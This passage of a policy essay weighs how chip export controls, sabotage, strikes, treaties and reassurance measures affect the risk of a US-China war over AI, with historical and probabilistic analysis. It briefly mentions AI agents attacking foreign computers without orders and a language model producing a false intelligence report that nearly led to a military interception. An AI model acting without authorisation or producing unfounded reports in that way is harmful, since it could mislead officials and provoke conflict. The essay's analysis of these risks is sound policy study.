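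One of the sources blamed this delay partly on better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation of their models. Zhipu released a smaller model in November and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the same combined pressure from government and rival companies. The earlier controls probably delayed Chinese labs by some months, and the new one could delay them further, but neither has stopped them.

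### How China has answered

China's first significant response came in May 2023, when regulators barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron. That summer Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and military electronics. On 3 December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

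The rare-earth controls of 2025 were much more powerful. Rare earths are a group of metals with uses including strong magnets, and China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences to export seven of them, mainly in reply to President Trump's tariffs. In October, soon after Washington extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China added five more. It also claimed control over some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, a method the United States had long used for chips.

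Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea. China suspended its October measures for a year, and the United States suspended the blacklist extension. Weeks later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. He may have had several reasons, including Nvidia's lobbying, but the episode suggests that Beijing can make Washington retreat by economic means, which would give it less reason to consider force.

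China's proposal of 16 October 2026 to control exports of 23 AI technologies looks less like retaliation. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps, and that technology already published would be exempt. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. American labs depend little on Chinese AI technology, so the proposal would hardly slow them.

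A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the November rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, after Trump and Xi had met again, China instead extended its suspension of the mineral restrictions on the United States until 27 January 2027. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) describes the extension as an effort to avoid escalation.

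China could still respond more strongly. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension of China's October 2025 rare-earth measures now ends on 10 January. The deadline for data centres follows in February. If Washington refuses most of the licences, Beijing could let both suspensions lapse. China never suspended its April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in missile magnets. American stocks of interceptors are already low after the war with Iran, so a Chinese cut-off could affect the military balance as well as trade.

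The exchange between the United States and China has stayed economic through several rounds of tightening, which is good evidence that controls of this severity do not quickly lead to war. It is much weaker evidence about a complete cut-off, because Chinese companies always had ways around the controls and Washington relaxed some of them. Japan also took no military action against the United States during the first year of American trade restrictions, and went to war with it only after those restrictions had become nearly total.

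### Why Japan went to war in 1941

Japan had been fighting to conquer much of China since 1937. In July 1940 the United States began requiring licenses for exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal. In September it banned sales of all scrap iron and steel, as Japanese troops were entering northern Indochina, then a French colony. Japan joined an alliance with Germany and Italy, built up its stocks and kept negotiating.

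In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, within bombing range of British Malaya. On 26 July President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Japan could then buy American oil only if US officials licensed both the shipment and the payment, and they never released the money. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also froze Japanese assets.

Japan had bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. On 31 July the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that reserves would last two years, or a year and a half if Japan went to war. He was not sure that Japan would win, but he thought it should strike before the oil ran down. Over the next four months Japan's leaders came to a decision that combined several judgements:

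1. Without new oil, the fleet would eventually stop moving, and Japan would have to accept whatever terms the United States set.
2. The American terms included leaving China, which the army refused to do after four years of war.
3. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, produced more oil than Japan used, and had weak defences.
4. The United States would probably fight if Japan seized them, and could attack the tanker route from the Philippines, so Japan had to attack American forces first.
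5. The American navy was growing so fast that Japan's chances would be worse in every later year.

The last judgement is an example of the fear of decline described in theories of preventive war. The embargo set a deadline for acting on that fear, because Japan had a two-year oil reserve and used up about a sixth of it during four months of talks. Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oil, fortify the Pacific islands and wait for Americans to tire of the war. They did not expect to conquer the United States.

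Historians disagree about how much to blame the embargo. Jeffrey Record, in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), argues that American pressure left Japan to choose between war and a humiliating surrender of its ambitions, though he also blames Japanese aggression. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) describes officers who had wanted an empire with its own raw materials since the First World War, because they thought a country dependent on imports could not win a long war. On this account, dependence pushed Japan towards conquest well before anyone cut off its oil, and the embargo mainly affected when Japan fought the United States.

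Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Jonathan Utley's *Going to War with Japan* (1985) argues that he wanted to keep some oil flowing, and that officials led by Dean Acheson of the State Department blocked Japan's payments for it while Roosevelt was away meeting Churchill. By the time he learned of this, backing down would have looked weak. Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), thinks the policy was more deliberate. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union in June, and Roosevelt wanted to keep Japan from attacking the Soviets from the east.

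If Utley is right, the same thing could happen with chip controls, which also depend on officials deciding one licence at a time. By approving no licences, officials could impose a much harsher policy than their leader had chosen. The November 2026 rule leaves this kind of discretion to the Commerce Department.

### How far chips resemble oil

China has better substitutes for the restricted chips than Japan had for American oil. Japan's plants for making oil from coal produced only a small fraction of what the government had planned, and no other large supplier would sell it oil. Chinese developers can use Huawei's chips, older Nvidia chips, whatever computing power they can still rent, and better algorithms. These make up for only part of the shortage, but they let AI development continue.

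Chip restrictions also put China under less time pressure than the oil embargo put on Japan, because ships burn oil, while a chip goes on working for years. If Japan had a two-year oil reserve and no imports, it would have half left after one year and none after two. If China bought no more chips and 15 per cent of its existing ones failed or became useless each year, it would still have 72 per cent of its compute after two years and 52 per cent after four. China's armed forces and most of its economy would also keep running, because the controls cover only the most advanced chips. Chhabra puts China's total semiconductor imports in 2024, two years after the controls began, at more than 400 billion dollars.

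Chip restrictions weaken China's position relative to the United States. *2028* cites a study which found that, with tighter controls, American developers would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. A government that is falling behind usually has no particular deadline for acting. But Chinese leaders could face one if they came to believe that the United States would have superintelligence in, say, eighteen months and would use it to dominate them. They would then have about as long as Nagano gave the Japanese navy. Anthropic's paper argues that firmer controls could "lock in" an American lead of 12 to 24 months, and claims like this could create such a belief in Beijing.

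Japan also stood to gain far more by seizing oil fields than China would by seizing Taiwan's chip factories. Dutch engineers wrecked many of the wells and refineries before the Japanese arrived, but repair crews from Japan restored them, and by 1943 the captured fields were producing about three-quarters as much as before the war. Getting the oil home was harder, because American submarines sank the tankers. Japan could supply the drilling equipment, pumps and skilled workers that an oil well needs, but an advanced chip factory depends on machines, parts, chemicals and software from several countries, and most of those countries would join sanctions against China.

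Finally, Japan knew what it would have to give up for oil and was unwilling to do so. Washington has set no comparable terms for lifting its chip controls, since its declared purpose is to stay ahead. The two governments have still traded chips against minerals and tariffs, and each deal has given China something without a fight, so the lack of set terms may be less dangerous than it sounds. Current chip controls resemble the partial American restrictions of 1940 more than the freeze of 1941. A ban on all semiconductor sales to China, or a blockade of its oil, would be much closer to the 1941 freeze.

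### China's claim to Taiwan

Taiwan matters more to the risk of war than chips do on their own, because China has threatened for decades to take the island by force. The Chinese Communist Party won the mainland in 1949, and its defeated enemies withdrew to Taiwan. Beijing has treated the separation ever since as an unfinished civil war and a legacy of foreign aggression, and its stated reasons for threatening force have nothing to do with AI. It shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, long before Taiwan made chips. In 1995 and 1996, it fired missiles into waters near Taiwan in response to the Taiwanese president's visit to the United States and the island's first direct presidential election.

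China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law lists three conditions for using "non-peaceful means": Taiwan secedes, major incidents occur that would lead to its secession, or the possibility of peaceful unification is completely exhausted. Xi said in 2019 that China would not promise to give up the use of force and that the dispute should not pass from generation to generation. A 2022 government white paper repeated that position and presented unification as essential to national rejuvenation.

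These statements suggest that China would have reasons to attack Taiwan even if AI did not exist, and that it would not attack merely to get more chips. But public statements may leave out motives that would sound greedy. In 2022 Chen Wenling, chief economist at a state-run research centre in Beijing, said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must take Taiwan and seize TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker. This is close to Japan's reasoning about the East Indies, but Chen is only one economist, and Chinese leaders have not repeated the remark in public.

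### How chip controls could affect a war over Taiwan

Some critics say that controls make war more likely by reducing China's stake in keeping Taiwan's factories running. Former Taiwanese president Tsai Ing-wen called the island's chip industry a "silicon shield", because everyone, including China, would suffer if fighting stopped it. TSMC's sales give the critics some support. China's share of its revenue fell from about 20 per cent in 2019 to about 10 per cent in 2021, after Washington had stopped the company from making chips for Huawei.

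China still has a lot to lose from a war over Taiwan. Its factories need huge numbers of ordinary chips from the island for cars, phones and the electronics they export. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost China nearly 17 per cent of its output in the first year, and much of that would come from lost trade and sanctions, which AI chip controls barely affect. The controls have probably weakened this deterrent a little, but it was never strong protection for Taiwan, because the Chinese government regards the island as its own territory.

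Supporters of controls reply that withholding chips denies China the means to fight. Anthropic says the Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. If AI becomes decisive in war, fewer chips should mean a weaker attack. But most missiles, ships and aircraft use older chips that China can make itself, and Chhabra says China has more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. So the controls could do little to prevent an invasion in the next year or two. They might weaken China's forces later, and Chinese commanders who expected that would have a reason to fight sooner.

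China almost certainly could not capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order, according to TSMC, the company that owns most of them. Its then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that nobody could control TSMC by force, because its factories need constant contact with suppliers and customers abroad. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most important machines, could disable those machines remotely. Fighting or power cuts could ruin other machines, and many engineers would leave. China might eventually get some older production lines running, and its engineers would learn from the equipment, but it could not expect a supply of advanced chips soon enough to matter in an AI race.

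This removes the motive that Japan had in 1941, but a Chinese government that could not use the factories might still gain by halting their production, because American AI depends on them more than Chinese AI does. Chhabra told the Senate that Taiwan makes most American-designed AI chips, although some production has moved to the United States. The following figures are invented and assume that controls have pushed China into making more chips at home.

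| New compute each year | China, before and after Taiwan's factories stop | United States, before and after | American advantage, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without chip controls | 100, then 20 | 300, then 30 | 3 to 1, then 1.5 to 1 |
| With chip controls | 40, then 30 | 300, then 30 | 7.5 to 1, then 1 to 1 |

If the factories stopped, China would lose 80 units of compute a year without controls but only 10 with them. Under controls, a stoppage would also eliminate the American advantage in new chips, though the total American lead would shrink much more slowly because the United States would keep the chips it already had. Even so, the better the controls work, the more China could gain in relative terms from blockading the factories or hitting them with missiles.

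Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into war. FP Analytics applies the same logic when it warns that Beijing might move against the island to stop an American breakthrough. No Chinese leader has publicly endorsed this reasoning, and there is no direct evidence that Beijing plans this way. Chinese leaders would also have to care enough about the AI balance to accept a ruined economy, a probable war with the United States and the destruction of an industry they hope to own one day. The reasoning would be most likely to sway a government that already wanted to take Taiwan and was close to a decision.

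Moving chip production out of Taiwan would gradually weaken the case for such an attack. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. But new factories take years to build, and Chinese leaders who saw them going up would know they were losing the chance to cripple American AI by attacking Taiwan. Once the factories were running, Beijing might also conclude that the United States had less reason to defend the island.

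## Slowing AI by agreement or restraint instead of by force

Export controls, sabotage and bombing all slow a rival's AI without the rival's consent. A government that fears a rival's AI could instead negotiate limits on both programmes, promise not to abuse its own lead, or make itself harder to hurt. Limits reduce the motive for war by slowing the shift in power, promises by making the shift less frightening, and better protection by making it easier to survive.

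### What each side would have to check

The most detailed plan for a verified slowdown is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would ban repeating it. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

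A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take about a month. Inspectors would therefore have to find clusters far smaller than a frontier data centre.

Small clusters also become more dangerous as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods and better AI chips. Its proponents regret this ban but consider it necessary.

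| What each side would check | How | How ready the method is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New chips | Follow production at the few factories that make them | Feasible now |
| Existing chips | Sales records, power use, spies and whistleblowers | Feasible for large sites, harder for small or smuggled stocks |
| Whether chips are training new models | Inspectors and cameras on site, and slow cables between chips that make large training runs impractical | Feasible with physical access, but remote checks are not yet secure |
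| What existing models are doing | Monitoring of the tasks people give them | Unclear |
| Banned research | Interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, asylum for whistleblowers | Untested, though top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers |

The problem in the fourth row has grown since Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025. They thought existing models could do little to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. A data centre that trains nothing might now be running thousands of AI systems that do AI research, and inspectors could rule that out only by looking at confidential work.

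In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe raise the broader objection that AI falls in an arms control "dead zone", because its civilian and military uses are often identical and checking them would expose both military and commercial secrets. They would rather have leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware. That could reduce misunderstandings, but it would not slow AI. Counting chips and operations avoids part of the problem, since a cap on training applies whatever the model is for. But the draft allows lighter monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, where each government would most expect the other to cheat.

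If the checks worked, they would weaken two motives for war. A slower shift in power leaves more time for bargaining, and inspections reduce false alarms. In the earlier example of American analysts watching China, only 9 of 108 alarms were real. If inspectors visited after every alarm, recognised nine in ten of the real cases and wrongly suspected 2 per cent of the others, about 8 real alarms and 2 false ones would remain. The share of alarms that were real would rise from 8 to 80 per cent.

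### When a state cheats or refuses to join

Under the draft, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the governing council then orders an inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Inspectors could be on site about a week after the complaint if the council decided at once.

However, the council must agree unanimously to an inspection, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the stricter Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Even so, no member asked for an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

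If a country blocks inspections or openly breaks the limits, the draft allows "protective actions", including sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. A state needs credible evidence that the target is working towards superintelligence, and must first try measures such as sanctions unless the matter is urgent. It does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards. The state must say publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the target's government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

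A country that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other countries could still attack it if it then pursued superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had argued for this kind of enforcement in a 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wanted a worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on unauthorised data centres. He argued that nuclear-armed signatories should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to enforce the ban, even against a country that had not signed it. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes. He later explained that he meant conventional attacks, even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first.

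Yudkowsky's reasoning is that superhuman AI built anywhere with present methods would kill everyone, including the people who built it. Let e be the amount by which a strike reduces the probability of human extinction, n the amount by which it raises the probability of nuclear war, and k the deaths in such a war as a fraction of humanity. The strike saves lives on average if

e > kn.

If a nuclear war would kill a quarter of humanity and the strike adds a 10 per cent chance of one, the strike must reduce the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points to prevent more expected deaths than it causes. Counting future generations would lower this threshold. The strike may reduce the risk only slightly if it delays the project by just some months or if another country is close behind, so even someone who is nearly certain that the data centre would kill everyone can't assume that the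 strike meets the threshold.

Yudkowsky also wanted the countries enforcing the ban to announce their intentions well in advance, because he thinks unclear warnings helped start both world wars. Clear warnings would help deter a government that believed them. But a nuclear-armed government that thought superintelligence was safe might expect its own threats to make the enforcing countries back down, and then each side would be relying on the other to give way.

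### Whether agreed rules make force safer

If Washington and Beijing had both accepted rules limiting AI development, using force against most third countries would be much safer. The target could not expect either of them to defend it, and neither would suspect the other of using the attack to get ahead in AI. An American envoy sought this kind of acceptance from Khrushchev in 1963, when he raised China's nuclear programme with him, but did not get it. Russia would be the hardest case, since it could refuse to join and has thousands of nuclear weapons.

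Agreed rules on AI development would help the United States and China more before an attack than after one. The rules would apply to both countries, so a country accused of cheating could comply without falling behind. For China, those terms are much better than export controls meant to preserve an American lead. Inspections would also give each side better evidence of whether the other was complying.

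If one of them attacked anyway, the promise not to retaliate would probably do little to prevent retaliation. It covers only proportionate actions based on credible evidence, and a government whose data centres had just been bombed would dispute both the proportionality and the evidence. The attacker and the victim would also both sit on the council that reviewed the attack. The draft would make an attack easier, because it gives the American and Chinese governments all the unfiltered inspection data, including where the chips are. Sharing that data might discourage cheating, but it might also make a quick strike more tempting.

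Suppose an authorised strike is as likely to cause war as an unauthorised one, at 50 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious dispute over ten years, and one such dispute in five leads to a strike, the risk of war from enforcement over that period is 1 per cent. The agreement's main benefit is to keep serious disputes unlikely and to make those that do occur unlikely to lead to a strike. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They included protective actions in the draft because they think the threat would exist anyway and is safer when everyone knows the terms.

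The larger obstacle is that neither government wants such an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest building up to one in stages, starting with transparency.

### Promising not to abuse a lead

A country that will not slow its AI development can still try to convince its rivals that they would survive if it succeeded. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could do this and find that most ordinary gestures prove little. An American government that secretly planned to dominate China would also make expensive goodwill gestures if they kept China from attacking in the meantime, so the expense does not show that its intentions are peaceful.

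A promise is more convincing if breaking it carries a penalty. In Patell and Guest's formal model, if V is what an aggressive government would gain from dominance and m is the penalty, the government keeps its word only when

m ≥ V.

If dominance is worth 100 and the resulting scandal costs 5, the promise is empty, which is the commitment problem again.

Some of the measures they suggest could begin soon. The president could appoint officials with a record of restraint, Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action, and AI companies could train their models to respect other countries' sovereignty. None of these would be enough alone. More drastic measures would create larger penalties or make an attack physically harder:

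- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a third country, which would let Americans use them remotely but could seize or destroy them if Washington attacked a rival.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy has attacked.
- It could install a mechanism that automatically cuts the power to vital American military data centres if the United States strikes first.

Patell and Guest admit that these ideas are far outside what any American government would now accept. The ideas also have technical weaknesses. A country with superior weapons might take its chips back by force, and an enemy might trick the automatic mechanism into disabling American defences.

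China would also need to check that known American models could not or would not help with an attack, and that no secret models existed. Checking for secret models is about as demanding as verifying a slowdown. China also might not believe that a promise from the president covered private companies. When DeepMind, a British company owned by Google's parent, built a program that beat the best human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

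But China might not need complete reassurance. In the earlier example, China preferred war if it thought the probability of American domination was above 53 per cent, and a successful American disruption campaign raised its estimate from 38 to 58 per cent. This assumed an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage against China. If restraint measures lowered that chance to 70 per cent, the overall estimate would fall to 50 per cent, just below the threshold. Modest and imperfect promises could matter when a government is undecided about war, although boasting about winning the AI race makes them harder to believe.

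### Making a lead less dangerous

Two RAND proposals would reduce fear of a rival's AI without relying on the rival's good intentions. Under Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI systems harder to disable and prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that it could avoid disaster however the technology developed. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it.

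Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". It has four parts:

1. The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development.
2. The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere.
3. It keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall far behind.
4. It protects its AI industry and the rest of society against attacks and accidents, through better computer security, backup systems and disaster planning.

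Mazarr considers the fourth part the most important. He thinks nuclear peace lasted because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so he wants potential attackers to know that the United States could also retaliate in a world with advanced AI.

Resilience could solve part of the bargaining problem. In the earlier example of a two-year shift in power, the declining state expected to keep only 20 per cent of everything afterwards, so peace was worth 28 points to it and war was worth 45. If it protected itself well enough to secure 40 per cent by its own efforts, without having to trust anyone, peace would be worth 46 points and it would no longer have a reason to attack.

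The proposals have drawbacks. Mazarr recommends hiding AI facilities and spreading them out. If China did the same, American intelligence would know less about Chinese AI, which conflicts with his second aim. Resilience also takes years to build. Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, but faster progress might leave the defences unfinished.

Neither proposal would satisfy people who want the whole world to develop AI more slowly. Mazarr's includes work on keeping AI under human control, but companies would still develop AI at full speed. Both proposals are much better suited to preventing a rival from gaining a monopoly.

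### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a larger part of the talks each time. At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that they also agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. A new Board of Trade would handle "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* concluded that this appeared to exclude advanced chips, AI and export controls from the board's discussions. A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was that the meeting had made dialogue on AI more practical.

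Xi visited Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. The visit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

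The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This may be the most important result. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that agreement. The 2026 understanding covers more decisions but is less clearly defined.

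The announced measures are meant to manage crises. None of them limits training, chips or research, or lets inspectors into a data centre, but they could still prevent a war. If an American company's AI agents attacked Chinese computers without orders, Washington could use the incident channel to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), by Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, argues that such narrow cooperation doesn't require trust or slower AI development, because both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread.

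### Would disruption end the talks or push them forward?

Chip controls have not ended the talks so far. The United States tightened its restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, but the leaders still met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that both leaders said relations should stay stable, although they had not resolved their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improved relationship.

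Some supporters of disruption expect it to make China negotiate. Salib and Goldstein, for example, want Washington to use the threat of throttling Chinese AI to get a deal on the pace of AI development. The 2025 trade dispute gives them some support, since pressure from both sides ended in a bargain. But that bargain covered minerals, tariffs and chips, and neither country agreed to develop AI more slowly.

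Chinese commentators, by contrast, said that Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that more restrictions would only make China more self-sufficient, according to Asia Times (2026). Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen partly support the second claim. He said China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. If China does not want the chips already on offer, Washington may get less in return for offering more.

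Sabotage and bombing would probably do more harm to negotiations. Covert sabotage does not make a later agreement impossible, since Iran agreed to strict limits on its nuclear programme and to inspections in 2015, five years after the Stuxnet cyberattack was discovered. But economic sanctions probably did much more than sabotage to produce that agreement. Iran restricted inspections after its nuclear sites were bombed in 2025. Soviet threats in 1969 helped persuade China to negotiate, but also led it to put its forces on alert.

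Sabotage could be especially damaging to an agreement on AI, because verification would depend on letting foreigners near chips, data centres and researchers. If Chinese engineers had recently found American malware in a training cluster, officials in Beijing would suspect that American inspectors were preparing the next attack.

Chip controls are easier to exchange for an agreement than any other form of disruption, because a government can lift them in return for limits and restore them if the other side cheats. Washington has not made that offer. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American labs needed to keep their lead, a demand China cannot meet by agreeing to a slowdown that binds both countries equally.

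## Estimating how much disruption adds to the risk of war

Neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to slow down, so the most likely alternative to more disruption is a continued race. War might break out during that race even without sabotage, so the risk added by disruption is only whatever exceeds this baseline. Some of the baseline risk has little to do with AI, since the two countries could fight over Taiwan for reasons they already have, but the race also contributes to it. Frelinger and Mueller consider an all-out race a serious danger to the United States if governments expect whoever reaches AGI first to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. According to the RAND findings that Clark quotes, a preventive attack is most likely when leaders hold such beliefs.

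Accidents also add to the risk of war, and disruption could make them more dangerous. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Stopping one ship would more likely have caused a crisis than a war, so the paper's title is probably too strong. The incident had nothing to do with chip controls or sabotage, but the same mistake would be more dangerous if China had just found American malware in its data centres.

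### From one act to war

Three probabilities can stand in for the five steps from covert sabotage to war, and they also fit open kinds of disruption:

- d, the chance that the target discovers the act and blames the United States (or China, if China did it);
- f, the chance that the target then answers with force, meaning that it does serious damage in return, by hacking or with weapons;
- w, the chance that this exchange becomes open fighting between the two armed forces.

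The risk of war from the act is d × f × w. With the invented values 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, it is 1 per cent.

Doubling any of the three probabilities doubles the result, so the one people know least about matters most. The table varies each probability over an invented but plausible range for covert sabotage, while keeping the other two at their original values.

| Probability | Low value | High value | Risk of war from one act |
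| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and blame (d) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.8 per cent |
| Answer with force (f) | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 4 per cent |
| Exchange becomes war (w) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 to 2.5 per cent |

Any single estimate of the risk from sabotage depends mostly on a guess about how likely the target is to respond forcefully. The record of cyber conflict suggests that a forceful response to ordinary operations is unlikely, but it includes few attacks as damaging as a campaign to delay China's AI by a year. The risk is 0.03 per cent if all three probabilities take their low values and 18 per cent, or 600 times as much, if they all take their high values.

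Under the same formula, the risk depends heavily on the kind of disruption. The target of a missile strike would almost certainly know who launched it, so d is close to 1. If f is 0.7 and w is 0.5, one strike carries a 35 per cent risk of war. Past strikes on nuclear programmes help little in choosing these values, because no target was as powerful as China is now. For a tightening of chip controls, d is also 1 because Washington announces it, but f is probably tiny, since four years have passed without any use of force.

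The chain leaves out some routes to war. A government that never discovered the sabotage might conclude from its slow progress that it was falling permanently behind, and attack for that reason. An undiscovered campaign could therefore add to the risk, especially if it succeeded. A government might also blame the wrong country for the sabotage.

### Why repeated acts are not independent

A government that relied on sabotage would have to keep repeating it. If each of ten acts carries a 1 per cent risk of war and the acts are independent, the risk from all ten is

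1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6 per cent.

In a real campaign, earlier acts would change the risk from later ones. Engineers who find one piece of malware look for more, and leaders who let the first attack pass may feel unable to ignore the fifth. Suppose the risk of war is 1 per cent for the first act and rises by half a percentage point with each later act, reaching 5.5 per cent for the tenth. The total risk across all ten acts is then about 28 per cent.

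The attacker could also stop the first time an act is discovered. With d at 0.5, a campaign planned for ten acts would almost certainly be discovered, but the target would have only one occasion to retaliate, so the total risk would be about 2 per cent (0.1 × 0.2, times a chance of discovery near 1). Such a campaign would last only about two acts on average, so it would cause much less delay than one that continued for all ten.

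The acts are also linked because the risk of each depends on how Chinese leaders would respond to sabotage, which is unknown at the start. They may have privately decided to tolerate it or to answer it with missiles, and either decision would apply to every act in the campaign. If the first few acts drew no retaliation, the government behind them would have some reason to think China tolerant, but it might not have reached China's limit yet.

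### Subtracting the wars that a slowdown might prevent

Let D be the risk of war that a campaign creates, R the risk that the race would otherwise lead to war, and v the share of R that the campaign removes. When the risks are small,

added war risk ≈ D − vR.

If the campaign removes half of the 6 per cent risk of war invented earlier for an unrestrained race, ten independent acts add a net 6.6 percentage points or so (9.6 − 3). The campaign that stops at the first discovery would reduce the risk by about 1 point (2 − 3) if it had the same effect on the race, but it probably would not with so few acts. If it removed only a tenth of the race's risk, it would add about 1.4 points (2 − 0.6).

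The share v is at least as hard to estimate as D, and it is negative if disruption convinces China that it will never catch up. It also depends on how long the tense period lasts, a concern Sarah Kreps raises in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. If a race carries a 1 per cent annual risk of war for six years, and a slower race carries a 0.5 per cent annual risk for twelve years, the total risk is about the same.

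A campaign also gives the other side a reason to start its own. In Root's game, where a single round ends in mutual sabotage, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the contest less stable. If China answered ten American acts with ten of its own, each with the same 1 per cent risk, D would nearly double to 18 per cent. Supporters of disruption who count only their own government's acts will underestimate the risk.

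### What experts expect over Taiwan

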